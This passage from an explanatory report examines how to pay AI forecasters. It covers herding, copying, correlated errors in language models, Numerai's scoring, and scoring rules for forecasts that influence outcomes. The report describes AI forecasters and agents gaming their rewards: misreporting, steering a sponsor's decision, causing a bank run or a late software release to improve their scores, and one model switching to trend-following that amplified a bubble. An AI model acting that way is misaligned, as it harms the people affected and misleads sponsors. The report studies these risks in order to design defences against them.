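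Abhijit Banerjee described this kind of herding in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who called it an information cascade. If each forecaster in the example follows its own evidence whenever the two sides balance, a large group ends up in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time. A majority vote of 21 forecasters who could not see one another's bets would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

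A moving price protects against cascades much better than fixed odds do. After two "yes" bets, the price should be about 84 cents. If the third forecaster's estimate is 70 cents, it profits by selling, and the sale reveals its evidence. Cascades are therefore mainly a danger when a sponsor collects yes-or-no answers one after another. The sponsor can check for a cascade by hiding the earlier answers from a random half of the forecasters. If answers vary much more within that half, the other forecasters were following earlier answers.

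### Protecting a reputation

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who want to look skilled. Skilled managers tend to receive the same information because they all see something true, while unskilled managers receive unrelated noise. Agreeing with the others therefore makes a manager look skilled, and a manager who fails along with everyone else looks unlucky rather than unskilled. As a result, a manager can benefit from ignoring their own evidence and following the manager who moved first.

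An operator selling AI forecasts can face the same choice. Suppose its system estimates a 30% chance of an event, while every rival publishes 70%. The sponsor pays up to $100 for the forecast, depending on its Brier score, and drops any operator that is wrong when the others are right. If the contract is worth $10,000 to the operator, reporting 70% would lower its Brier pay by $16 on average, while reporting its honest 30% would carry a 30% chance of losing the contract, an average loss of $3,000.

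*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters who want to look well informed with forecasters competing in a contest. If clients take forecasts at face value, a forecaster who wants to look well informed is tempted to move towards the common expectation. Once clients allow for this, the forecasts are no longer biased, but they convey less detail. A winner-take-all contest encourages forecasters to differ from one another, because a correct forecast that nobody else made wins the whole prize. The same AI system may therefore stay close to the consensus in a client report and exaggerate its differences from it in a tournament.

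A sponsor can detect this shading by comparing the operator's report with the model's raw output, which the operator could log before adjusting it. The sponsor can also collect some forecasts confidentially and promise not to use them when deciding on renewal.

### Copying to save money

An operator that submits the Kalshi price as its own forecast gets the market's Brier score without paying for research. Requiring a stake does little to stop this, because an operator that copies a good forecast has little reason to expect a loss. The sponsor pays for a number it could have looked up, and if it averages the forecasts, it counts the price once for every operator that copied it.

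Copied forecasts tend to lag the original and repeat its mistakes. Forecasters who copy also fail when there is nothing to copy, so a sponsor should include some questions that have no public price. Numerai, a hedge fund that trades on stock predictions from outside participants, calculates two useful warning signs for each submission: its correlation with the fund's combined forecast and its highest correlation with any other submission.

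Evaluators can copy too. Bittensor is a network that pays for AI services in its own cryptocurrency. On each of its subnetworks, "miners" do a task and "validators" score their work. Bittensor gives validators with larger stakes more say in the combined scores, and pays validators partly for agreeing with the result. When the scores are public, a validator can copy them instead of evaluating the work. In response, Bittensor's developers let subnetworks hide new scores for a set time. This works only if the miners' performance changes during the delay, because otherwise the old scores are still accurate enough to copy.

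Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined the public records of 64 subnetworks and concluded that rewards depended overwhelmingly on stake and matched quality poorly. Bittensor has changed its reward rules since it began, so their result may not apply to every later version. It does show that participants with a large stake can earn a lot without good work when the payment rule rewards the stake itself.

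### Similar training

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same facts and misconceptions. Their forecasts can therefore agree even if their operators don't see one another's forecasts or try to match them. The table shows how a sponsor can tell this cause of agreement from the others.

| Cause | Why the forecasts agree | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from bets | Earlier bets contain evidence | Hide earlier bets from a random half of the forecasters |
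| Reputation | Being wrong alone costs more than being wrong together | Compare published reports with confidential ones or raw model output |
| Copying | Someone else's forecast is free | Ask questions with no public forecast to copy |
| Similar training | The models share knowledge and mistakes | Run the models separately and see whether they still fail on the same questions |

### What ten copies are worth

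Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If *N* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the average error is 1/*N* of a single forecaster's. If each pair of forecasters has an error correlation of *ρ*, the variance falls only to [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]/*N* of a single forecaster's. Turning that fraction upside down gives the *effective number of forecasters*, the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate:

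effective number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.7, the denominator is 7.3 and the effective number is about 1.4.

| Error correlation | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 40 forecasters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 40 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.43 |

As the number of forecasters with correlation *ρ* grows, their effective number approaches 1/*ρ*. For copies with a correlation of 0.7, this limit is about 1.43. Two forecasters with a correlation of 0.4 have the same effective number, so two moderately different models are worth as much as an unlimited number of those copies.

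*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured these correlations. The researchers had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The copies traded in an LMSR market for three rounds on each question and saw the current price before each trade. The average correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70.

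The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, with no upward trend as the number of agents grew.

The agents could see the price and learn from earlier bets, but most of their agreement came from the models and the questions. When Begin and colleagues ran models separately, copies of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes a group of ten equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

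### Before and after preference training

Developers usually train a language model on example answers, then use preference training, in which they show it pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the better one. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after a common form of preference training. The last two columns show the effective number for ten copies.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Effective number before | Effective number after |
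|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Princeton versions | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The Princeton model shows the largest increase, but its accuracy began close to the 50% it would get by guessing. Random guesses are wrong on different questions, so its low starting correlation partly reflects a lack of knowledge. The Tulu results are better evidence that preference training makes copies err together.

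Preference training made the larger Tulu model ten points more accurate, which is worth more than a diverse set of worse answers, so these results don't show that a sponsor should avoid it. But it would be a mistake to treat ten copies of that model as ten independent opinions. Moving the average forecast further from 50% helped in the tournament experiments with human forecasters, but doing so with copies of one model would make the forecast more confident with no new evidence to justify it.

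The exact figures may not apply to forecasting. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems have, and the questions had known answers. TruthfulQA also targets mistakes that many people repeat online, so it probably produces more shared errors than a typical set of questions about the future. A sponsor should calculate the correlation from its own settled questions.

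### Newer models and shared evidence

In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested newer models on real events. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they saved the results that four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi. They later had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek forecast from the same saved results, without seeing the market price.

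Averaging the four models gave a Brier score of 0.219, no better than the best single model's 0.217. The market did better, at 0.176. The models' forecasts also grew closer together in the last days before an event, but the error of their average barely changed, so their growing agreement didn't indicate greater accuracy.

One question concerned Norges Bank's interest-rate decision in September. The four models kept notes between forecasts, and all of their notes stressed softening inflation. All four lowered their forecasts of a rate rise while the market price went up, and the bank raised rates. The models came from four different developers, but they had read the same evidence and made the same mistake.

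Tao and colleagues found that switching search services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 spread across the four models. About four in five of the web pages appeared in only one service's results. A sponsor with several forecasters should therefore consider giving them different search services as well as different models. But some services are worse than others, and the experiment did not test whether pooling them improves forecasts.

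### Showing a model the price

In a separate trading test, Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price. On average, the model moved its forecast about halfway to that price. For example, a forecast of 70% typically became about 60% when the price was 50 cents. This improved the model's Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

The model would probably have been more accurate if it had moved closer to the price. When the researchers blended the four models' average with the price, the blend scored 0.189 with half the weight on the models and 0.179 with a fifth, while the price alone scored 0.176 (lower is better). Copying the price would have been the most accurate choice, but it would have given no new information to a sponsor that could already see the price.

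Moving halfway causes a different problem when AI forecasters trade only with one another. Suppose each forecaster in turn moves the price halfway to its own estimate. The last one determines half of the final price, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. Even if their estimates are independent, the effective number of estimates never exceeds three. The tenth forecaster should move the price only a tenth of the way, because nine others have already contributed to it. Nobody has tested whether language models make this adjustment.

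A sponsor can avoid the problem by asking for a forecast before showing the price and then letting the forecaster revise it. The first answer is the forecaster's independent view, and the size of the revision shows how strongly the price affects the forecaster.

### When pay for accuracy feeds a bubble

One might expect agents that earn more for accurate forecasts to keep prices close to what an asset is worth. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested this by repeating an economics experiment with language models in place of people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period, and the interest rate was 5%, so it was worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. But the agents' own forecasts set the price:

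price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The payment rewarded agreement with the other agents far more than knowledge of the asset's value. An agent earned up to 1,300 points per period, and the payment fell with the square of its error, reaching zero when it was off by 7. If all six agents keep forecasting 100, the price is 98.1. They miss by 1.9 and earn 93% of the maximum, even though the price is 64% above the asset's value of 60. If one of them forecasts 60 instead, it misses by about 32 and earns nothing.

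When all six agents used the same model, five of the 15 models tested produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Four of the five produced them in every run. Seven others had no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. In the original experiment, five of six groups of people produced bubbles.

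The results were harder to predict when Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had produced bubbles on their own, but about half of the 50 mixed runs had bubbles. Diversity helps when a sponsor averages independent forecasts, but it did not make this market stable.

Adding a more capable model did not reliably reduce the price swings either. The researchers placed one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, which tended to follow trends. Gemini began by forecasting 60, but this earned little, so it switched to predicting what the others would do. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously. It earned 320 points and made the swings smaller.

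A prediction-market contract is safer in one respect, because it eventually pays $1 or nothing regardless of what traders think. But agents still profit from forecasting one another when they plan to sell before settlement, or when a sponsor scores them against their own consensus because the real outcome is years away. A sponsor that must pay early should at least hold back part of the payment until the outcome is known.

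### Paying for what a forecaster adds

To discourage copying, a sponsor can pay each forecaster for the information it adds to the others' forecasts. The simplest method is to use the score-gap payment but replace the market price with the others' combined forecast. A forecaster that copies the group then earns nothing. If the group's forecast is right, a forecaster that randomly reports 20 points above or below it loses an average of 4 cents for each dollar of the payment scale.

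The forecaster should see the group's forecast before it makes its final report. Suppose a drug had an even chance of approval before any research. The group's evidence raises the probability to 60%, and the forecaster has separate evidence that alone would also raise it to 60%. If the forecaster doesn't see the group's forecast, it reports 60% and earns nothing, although it has evidence the others lack. If it does see the group's forecast, it can combine the two pieces of evidence. Each multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the combined odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Reporting 69% earns an average of 85 cents if the sponsor multiplies payments by 100.

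The forecaster has to recognise that its evidence is new. A model that only moves halfway towards the group would stay at 60% if the two forecasts were both 60%.

Paying a forecaster for how much it improves the group's average encourages it to exaggerate. Suppose the forecaster has a 10% weight in the average, the others report 60%, and it believes the probability is 65%. To bring the average to 65%, it would have to report 110%, so its best allowed report is 100%.

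### How Numerai pays for contribution

Numerai, a fund that says it manages about $700 million, has run the longest and largest experiment with this kind of payment. Participants build machine-learning models that rank stocks by expected performance, and the fund trades on the Meta Model, which combines their predictions and weights them by stake. In 2026 Numerai added tools that let AI agents do the research (Numerai, 2026).

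Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* explains how it measures what a model adds. The calculation puts the predictions and the Meta Model on a common scale, removes the part of the predictions that the Meta Model already contains, and checks whether the remainder goes with the stocks' later performance. If everything has the same spread, this amounts to:

contribution = corr(model, outcome) − corr(model, Meta Model) × corr(Meta Model, outcome)

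Because the scale is common, participants also cannot gain by making every prediction more extreme. The table applies the formula to five invented models, assuming the Meta Model has a correlation of 0.03 with the outcome. This correlation is small because stock returns are hard to predict.

| Model | Correlation with outcome | Correlation with Meta Model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the Meta Model | 0.030 | 1.0 | 0 |
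| Equally accurate and similar | 0.030 | 0.9 | +0.003 |
| Half as accurate but distinctive | 0.015 | 0.2 | +0.009 |
| Less accurate and similar | 0.020 | 0.9 | −0.007 |
| Random predictions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distinctive model adds three times as much as the similar one, even though it is only half as accurate.

The main tournament pays for both accuracy and contribution. Numerai's *Staking* gives the formula for rounds that opened on or after 6 November 2026:

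payout = stake × (8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC), limited to between −100% and +200% of the stake

Numerai's *Scoring* defines NCORR as a model's correlation with the outcome and NMMC as its contribution to the Meta Model, both measured after removing the effects of certain standard exposures. A model with an NCORR of 0.01 and an NMMC of 0.005 gains 24% of its stake. One with an NCORR of 0.02 and an NMMC of −0.01 loses 16%, although it is more accurate.

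Copying the Meta Model would earn nothing from NMMC but could still earn money from NCORR, so the formula reduces the reward for copying without removing it.

Numerai destroys, or "burns", the cryptocurrency that participants lose, so it does not collect their losses directly. It pays winners from its own holdings. A sponsor that copied Numerai would need a budget for prizes even in a year when most participants lost money, unlike the sponsor of a wagering mechanism.

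### Why Numerai changed its rules

Participants used to choose whether Numerai paid them for accuracy or contribution. In 2023, Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* reported that many of the largest stakers chose accuracy and earned money or lost little, while making the fund's portfolio worse. The average stake had gained 30.65% over a year in which the fund did poorly. Numerai said it hoped participants with nothing to add would stop staking.

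At the time, Numerai measured contribution by simulating each model's effect on the fund's final portfolio. This True Contribution score was closer to what the fund cared about, but participants could not calculate it, and it changed with the fund's size and trading settings. In January 2024, Numerai replaced it with MMC, a steadier score that participants could check. It also dropped its plan to pay for contribution alone and chose to pay for a mixture of accuracy and contribution. Numerai reported that its performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC, but this was not a controlled comparison, because markets, data and participants had changed too.

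Paying for accuracy as well as contribution gives participants a reason to stay when the Meta Model already gives their signal the right weight. A participant in the forum discussion *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024* pointed out that MMC measures whether a model's weight in the Meta Model should rise or fall, not how much the model has already helped. If two participants independently discover the same excellent signal and the Meta Model weights it correctly, neither earns anything from MMC, although the fund would suffer if both left.

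Numerai also had to limit its costs as stakes grew. It used a *payout factor*:

payout factor = the smaller of 1 and (threshold / total amount staked)

For years Numerai kept raising the threshold so that the factor stayed at 1. Its *Announcing new payouts system mini-release* explains that it stopped when stakes approached 300,000 NMR, its cryptocurrency, because they were growing exponentially. The factor still applies in Signals, a separate tournament with a threshold of 36,000 NMR, according to Numerai's *Staking* guide. If participants stake 72,000 NMR there, every gain and loss is halved. This protects the sponsor's budget, but bad forecasters also lose their influence more slowly as more money comes in.

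Numerai's main tournament now sets the payout factor to 1. Numerai introduced the current system on 28 August 2026 because a single stake used to back 24 unfinished rounds at once. A participant could lose up to 5% of its stake in each round, so it could in principle owe 120% of the stake. Now each round has its own stake. For example, a participant with 64 NMR puts 1 NMR on each of 64 overlapping rounds. Participants can no longer lose more than they staked, which let Numerai raise the limit on losses from 5% to 100% of a round's stake.

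Numerai scores each of the 64 rounds over 60 trading days, and neighbouring rounds share nearly all of those days. One bad quarter can therefore produce losses in dozens of rounds, so the rounds are far from independent bets.

Stakes can also give bad forecasters influence for a long time. In a reply to Numerai's 2023 announcement, a participant calculated that the 20 largest stakers controlled 50.6% of the Meta Model. Among these 20, those who had done worse than average over the previous year controlled 38.8% of the model, and those who had done better controlled 11.8%. One year's results depend a lot on luck, but losses had apparently not yet moved influence to the better forecasters. Weighting forecasters by their past scores would avoid this delay.

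### Whether paying for difference pays for noise

The simplest way to make forecasters differ is to make them less accurate. Begin and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0.7 to 1.5. The correlation between forecasters' errors fell from 0.65 to 0.21, and the effective number of forecasters in a group of ten rose from 1.5 to 3.4, but accuracy fell from 69.5% to 61.9%. A sponsor that paid for low correlation would have rewarded this change.

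Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, worked better. It lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. A sponsor looking only at the correlation could not have told which change was useful and which was harmful.

Numerai's measure does not have this flaw, because random predictions contribute zero on average. However, the limits on gains and losses can still make random predictions profitable. Suppose a model predicts at random and, without limits, its result would average zero and typically swing by 50% of its stake. Limiting losses to 100% and gains to 200% gives it an average profit of about 0.4% of its stake per round, because the limits cut more from its losses than from its gains. If the typical swing were 100%, the average profit would be about 7.5%. Under the earlier limits of 100% in both directions, the average profit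 would have been zero. A sponsor that wants to offer larger gains than losses should first check how often forecasters would reach the limits.

Another rule, which Numerai planned to introduce in mid-November 2026, would make noise less attractive by reducing winnings, but not losses, for models whose predictions change a lot between rounds. A model would keep all its winnings up to a score of 0.1 on Numerai's measure of change, 54% at 0.2 and 3.6% at 0.5. A model that made fresh random predictions every round would therefore keep almost none of its winnings and bear all its losses. But the rule would also penalise a model that changes its predictions for a good reason, so it would be a poor choice for a sponsor of news forecasts.

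Some participants raised a different objection in 2023. They expected people to keep retraining their models to fill the same gaps in the Meta Model, which would make the combined forecast swing from one style to another. Numerai has not published a comparison showing whether this happened. A sponsor can reduce the risk by measuring contribution over many rounds, so that filling a gap once is worth little.

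Contributions have to be measured over many rounds anyway, because they are small compared with luck. The forecaster with separate evidence about the drug earned an average of 85 cents per question, but it would gain $6.50 if the event happened and lose $11.90 if it did not. Even if it added the same amount of information every time, it would need about 400 unrelated questions before its average gain was two standard errors above zero.

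## Forecasters who can influence the outcome

The payment rules so far assume that the event turns out the same way whatever the forecaster reports. This assumption fails when people act on the forecast, or when the forecaster is an AI agent that can affect the event. A proper scoring rule can then pay more for a false report than for an honest one, and more for a predictable disaster than for an uncertain outcome.

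### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Suppose a forecast of *r* makes the true chance of a run 0.1 + 0.85*r*. If the forecast is 0%, the chance is 10%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.85 of a percentage point.

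Only one report is still correct after depositors have read it. Solving *r* = 0.1 + 0.85*r* gives 0.667, so a forecast of 66.7% produces a 66.7% chance of a run. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report a fixed point and treat it as the honest one. The table shows what the newspaper's forecaster would earn from the Brier payment.

| Report | True chance of a run after publication | Expected payment |
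|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $0.90 |
| 50% | 52.5% | $0.75 |
| **66.7%** | **66.7%** | **$0.78** |
| 80% | 78% | $0.83 |
| 100% | 95% | $0.95 |

The forecaster earns the most by reporting that a run is certain. If *f* is the true chance of a run after publication, the forecaster's expected payment is again 1 − *f*(1 − *f*) − (*r* − *f*)². Here the report also changes *f*, so the forecaster can reduce the uncertainty term, *f*(1 − *f*), by pushing *f* towards 0% or 100%.

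The payment therefore rewards a false report, since the newspaper prints 100% when the true chance is 95%. It also rewards the forecaster for making the outcome predictable, which does more damage because the run becomes 95% likely instead of 67%. A report of 0% would have cut the chance to 10% and earned only 5 cents less. An entry charge would not change which report pays best, and larger payments would strengthen the motive to cause the run.

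In the original version of the example, the report's effect on depositors is curved, and reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Honest reports of 10% and 90% would each earn 91 cents. But the forecaster earns the most, almost 95 cents, by reporting 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No report is self-consistent, because a report above 70% triggers care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other report leaves the risk at 90%. Under the Brier payment, the forecaster does best by reporting exactly 70%, which earns it 87 cents on average. The patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die. Reporting 71% would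 save most of them but earn the forecaster only 58 cents.

A model trained only on archived questions gets no reward for influence, because its reports cannot change the past. Hudson lists several ways a model could still come to influence outcomes. It might compare possible reports by the score it expects from each, or carry over a habit from training into a setting where its reports can affect events. An operator could also select for influence unintentionally by testing many versions on live questions and keeping the best scorers, since this would favour any version whose forecasts happened to make events more predictable.

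### How far a scoring rule can limit the damage

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with the Brier payment, the best-paid report differs from the true chance by at most the forecast's influence on the event multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. If each one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by 0.1 of a point, a report of 90% is wrong by at most 4 points, which many sponsors could accept.

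In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied whether audits could remove the remaining error. In one of Chan's models, the true chance drifts towards the forecast, as in the bank example. In another, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks assured. Suppose the candidate would have an 80% chance if the forecast had no effect. The forecaster then earns the most by reporting 68%, which makes the true chance 76%. The self-consistent report is 73%, but the forecaster reports less because a lower forecast keeps more supporters voting, which makes the result more predictable.

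Chan adds a penalty that grows with the size of the misreport, and proves that no proper scoring rule makes the honest report best unless the event has a 50% chance or is already certain. Larger penalties bring the report closer to the honest one but never all the way, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the misreport while the gain from influence grows in direct proportion to it. A tiny misreport therefore adds almost nothing to the expected penalty. In the bank example, if the expected penalty is $1 times the squared misreport, the forecaster reports 100%. At $5 it reports 70%, and at $50 it reports 67.0%, within half a point of the honest answer.

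Chan's exact solution is to pay a flat fee and keep the audit. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from influencing the outcome and can only lose by misreporting. However, a flat fee gives the operator no reason to pay for research, and the audit has to establish what the forecaster believed. Checking reports against the model's logged output would show whether the operator had altered a forecast, but not whether the model had learned to misreport its beliefs. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

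A different scoring rule can reduce the error without an audit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no events, if the sponsor knows a limit on the forecast's influence, certain exponential rules can keep the report as close to the true chance as the sponsor likes. However, they also prove that every rule with this guarantee makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error in the bank example under 5 points, an exponential rule would have to penalize a small misreport 17 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. To keep it under 1 point, the ratio would have to exceed a million.

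Even under these rules, the forecaster prefers some self-consistent reports to others. It favours either the highest or the lowest, depending on how the sponsor sets up the rule. In the version of the bank example with three such reports, the sponsor should clearly choose the setting that favours 10%, but on many questions a sponsor will not know which outcome to prefer.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the reports that paid best under the Brier score differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, roughly equivalent to putting one outcome's probability 7 percentage points too high and another's 7 points too low. The simulated effects were random, so errors in practice could be larger or smaller.

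The operator can avoid the problem by treating the latest true chance as fixed in each training round and training the forecaster to match it. In the simple bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% moves to 52.5%, then 54.6%, and reaches 66% after 20 rounds. It ends up honest because training never rewards it for changing the event. But honest reports can still do harm, because nothing in the training favours reports that make the bank safer. With three self-consistent reports, a forecaster that starts at 59% ends near 10%, and one that starts at 61% ends near 90%.

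Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets also settle near self-consistent prices when every trader is small. A small trader cannot move the price enough to change the event, so it can profit only by correcting the price. This protection disappears if one forecaster holds much of the market's capital.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to pay each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. If a forecaster makes the event more predictable, everyone's score rises and the gain cancels out.

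To apply this to the bank, suppose the newspaper publishes forecaster A's report, shows it to forecaster B, and asks B for a private report. If A reports 100%, the true chance becomes 95%, and B reports 95%. B's Brier payment averages 95.25 cents and A's averages 95, so A pays B the difference, a quarter of a cent on average. If A reports 66.7%, B agrees and neither pays the other. A's average result is always minus the squared difference between its report and the resulting true chance, so A does best with a self-consistent report.

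The weighted-score wagering rule already pays this way, apart from scale, when every forecaster stakes the same amount. Equally good forecasters break even on average, so the sponsor would have to add a fixed fee to cover their costs.

The cancellation depends on the forecasters knowing the same things. If B knows nothing and always answers 50%, its Brier payment is 75 cents whatever happens. A then gains 20 cents by reporting 100% and less than 3 cents by reporting honestly, so the motive to cause a run returns in full.

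Two copies of the same model would have nearly the same information, but if one operator owns both, their payments always add up to zero. The operator then gains nothing from honesty, and even a small bet against the bank would determine what it reports. Separate operators could also agree to report 100% together. B could gain by breaking the agreement, but only a quarter of a cent for each dollar of the payment scale. A sponsor therefore needs forecasters with different owners and similar information. Giving them the same documents helps, although it also makes their errors more alike.

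### When the forecaster can act

An AI agent with access to email, code or money can change some events directly. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to prepare a software release and also pays the agent's operator by Brier score to forecast whether the release will be on time. The agent reports a 20% chance. The operator will receive 36 cents if the release is on time and 96 cents if it is late, so it earns 60 cents more from a delay.

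Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied payments that never reward a forecaster for harming the sponsor. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster must receive at least as much when the sponsor's preferred outcome occurs as when it does not, whatever the forecaster reports. If there are more than two outcomes and the forecaster can freely shift probability between them, payments must rise in proportion to how much the sponsor values each outcome.

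The company can meet the condition by adding a $1 bonus for an on-time release. A report of 20% then pays $1.36 if the release is on time and $0.96 if it is late. The bonus does not depend on the report, so once the agent has finished its work, an honest forecast still earns the most. With a smaller bonus, an agent that reported 0% would earn more from a late release, because its Brier payment is $0 if the release is on time and $1 if it is late.

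A safe scheme is expensive when many forecasters can affect the event, because each of them needs a bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, its cost relative to an ordinary scheme grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

The bonus prevents harmful action but does not make a published forecast honest. If the newspaper pays its forecaster an extra $1 when the bank does not suffer a run, the forecaster earns the most by reporting a 0% chance of a run, rather than the 100% that paid best without the bonus. The true chance of a run falls to 10%, which is much better for depositors, but the newspaper tells them there is no risk.

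A bonus may be unnecessary if the forecaster would lose enough by acting badly. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and trade on whether it will succeed. Each week, both decide whether to work hard and then report a probability to a market that pays by the Brier score. When working hard brings a net loss or a net gain within a certain range, the employees act as they would have without the market and report honestly. If hard work brings a net loss, both therefore slack off and report honestly. If working hard and slacking off leave them equally well off, however, they may slack off and misreport.

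An AI agent may often be close to this last case. Its operator pays about the same for computing whether the agent writes good code or bad, so the contract has to pay more for good code. The model also relies on strong assumptions, namely that there are only two traders, that both know how much each affects the project, and that neither has bets elsewhere.

Bets elsewhere matter because a small stake can create a strong motive to change the outcome. If a contract that pays $1 for a late release costs 5 cents, 1,000 contracts cost $50 and pay $1,000 if the release is late. Anyone who could cause a delay for less than $950 could profit by buying them. Di and colleagues recall that the US Congress shut down a proposed market on terrorism over fears that it would give terrorists a reason to attack.

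### Using forecasts to choose between options

A sponsor might try to remove the influence by asking for a separate forecast for each decision it could make. The hospital would ask for a patient's risk with and without extra care, then choose the safer option. But it could score only the forecast for the option it chose.

If the forecaster honestly reports 20% with care and 90% without, the hospital provides the care and the forecaster earns 84 cents on average. If it instead falsely reports 95% with care, the hospital withholds the care and never tests that forecast. The hospital scores only the accurate 90% forecast, which earns the forecaster 91 cents on average. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that if a scoring rule for a single forecaster treats all outcomes alike, it cannot reliably lead the sponsor to the best option.

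Decision markets have the same weakness. They run one market for each option and cancel the trades on options the sponsor rejects. A trader who drives down the price of a good option gets its money back if the sponsor then rejects that option.

**Choosing at random.** The hospital can follow the forecasts 95% of the time, do the opposite 5% of the time, and divide each payment by the probability (95% or 5%) with which it chose that option. The forecaster's average pay is then the sum of its expected scores on both options, whichever one the hospital favours. An honest forecaster averages $1.75, and reporting 95% for care would reduce this by 56 cents. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) uses this method for groups whose members both make forecasts and vote on the decision, so that nobody can raise their forecasting income by voting for an easily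 predicted project.

Random choice is unacceptable for the hospital, because withholding care from 5% of these patients would cause 3.5 extra deaths for every 100 patients. Hudson points out that decision-makers often cannot commit to such choices, and the forecaster has no reason to be honest if it expects the hospital to back out. The payments also become erratic, with a maximum of about $1.05 for the usual option and $20 for the rare one. Random choice suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which of two advertisements to show.

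**Paying for a recommendation.** In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead have an expert recommend one option and forecast its result, and the sponsor follows the recommendation. The Brier payment with a $1 bonus for the good outcome works here too. If the patient's chance of survival under the recommended option is *s*, an honest expert earns 1 + *s*² dollars on average. That is $1.64 for recommending care, where the chance is 80%, and $1.01 for recommending no care, where it is 10%. The expert therefore recommends care and reports 80%.

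The sponsor does not need to choose at random, but the bonus has to reflect everything the sponsor values. An expert paid only if the patient survives would recommend the extra care even if it raised the patient's chances by one percentage point and took the last bed from someone who needed it more. The hospital also gets no reliable forecast for the option the expert did not recommend.

**Using two forecasters.** Under joint scoring, the hospital asks two forecasters about both options and believes the more favourable forecast for each. If A falsely reports a 95% risk if care is provided, B can report 20%. The hospital then provides the care, and B beats A by an average of 56 cents. Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the sponsor always chooses its best option, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this. If one forecaster knows more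 than the other, it can again profit by steering the sponsor, this time towards the options where its advantage in knowledge is largest.

A sponsor who is reluctant to ignore the less favourable of two forecasts can average them instead. With three or more forecasters, a single honest one may not move the average enough to expose a lie that the rest share. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) shows that the result holds for larger groups if forecasters can cooperate, because several of them can profit by overturning the lie together. Coordination between some of the forecasters can therefore help the sponsor, unlike common ownership of all of them.

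Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight options and eight outcomes. Networks trained on their own scores became more accurate about the options they steered the sponsor towards but less accurate overall, and the sponsor's results stopped improving. Joint scoring prevented this and reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. This is only a first test, because the setting was very different from a language model forecasting real events.

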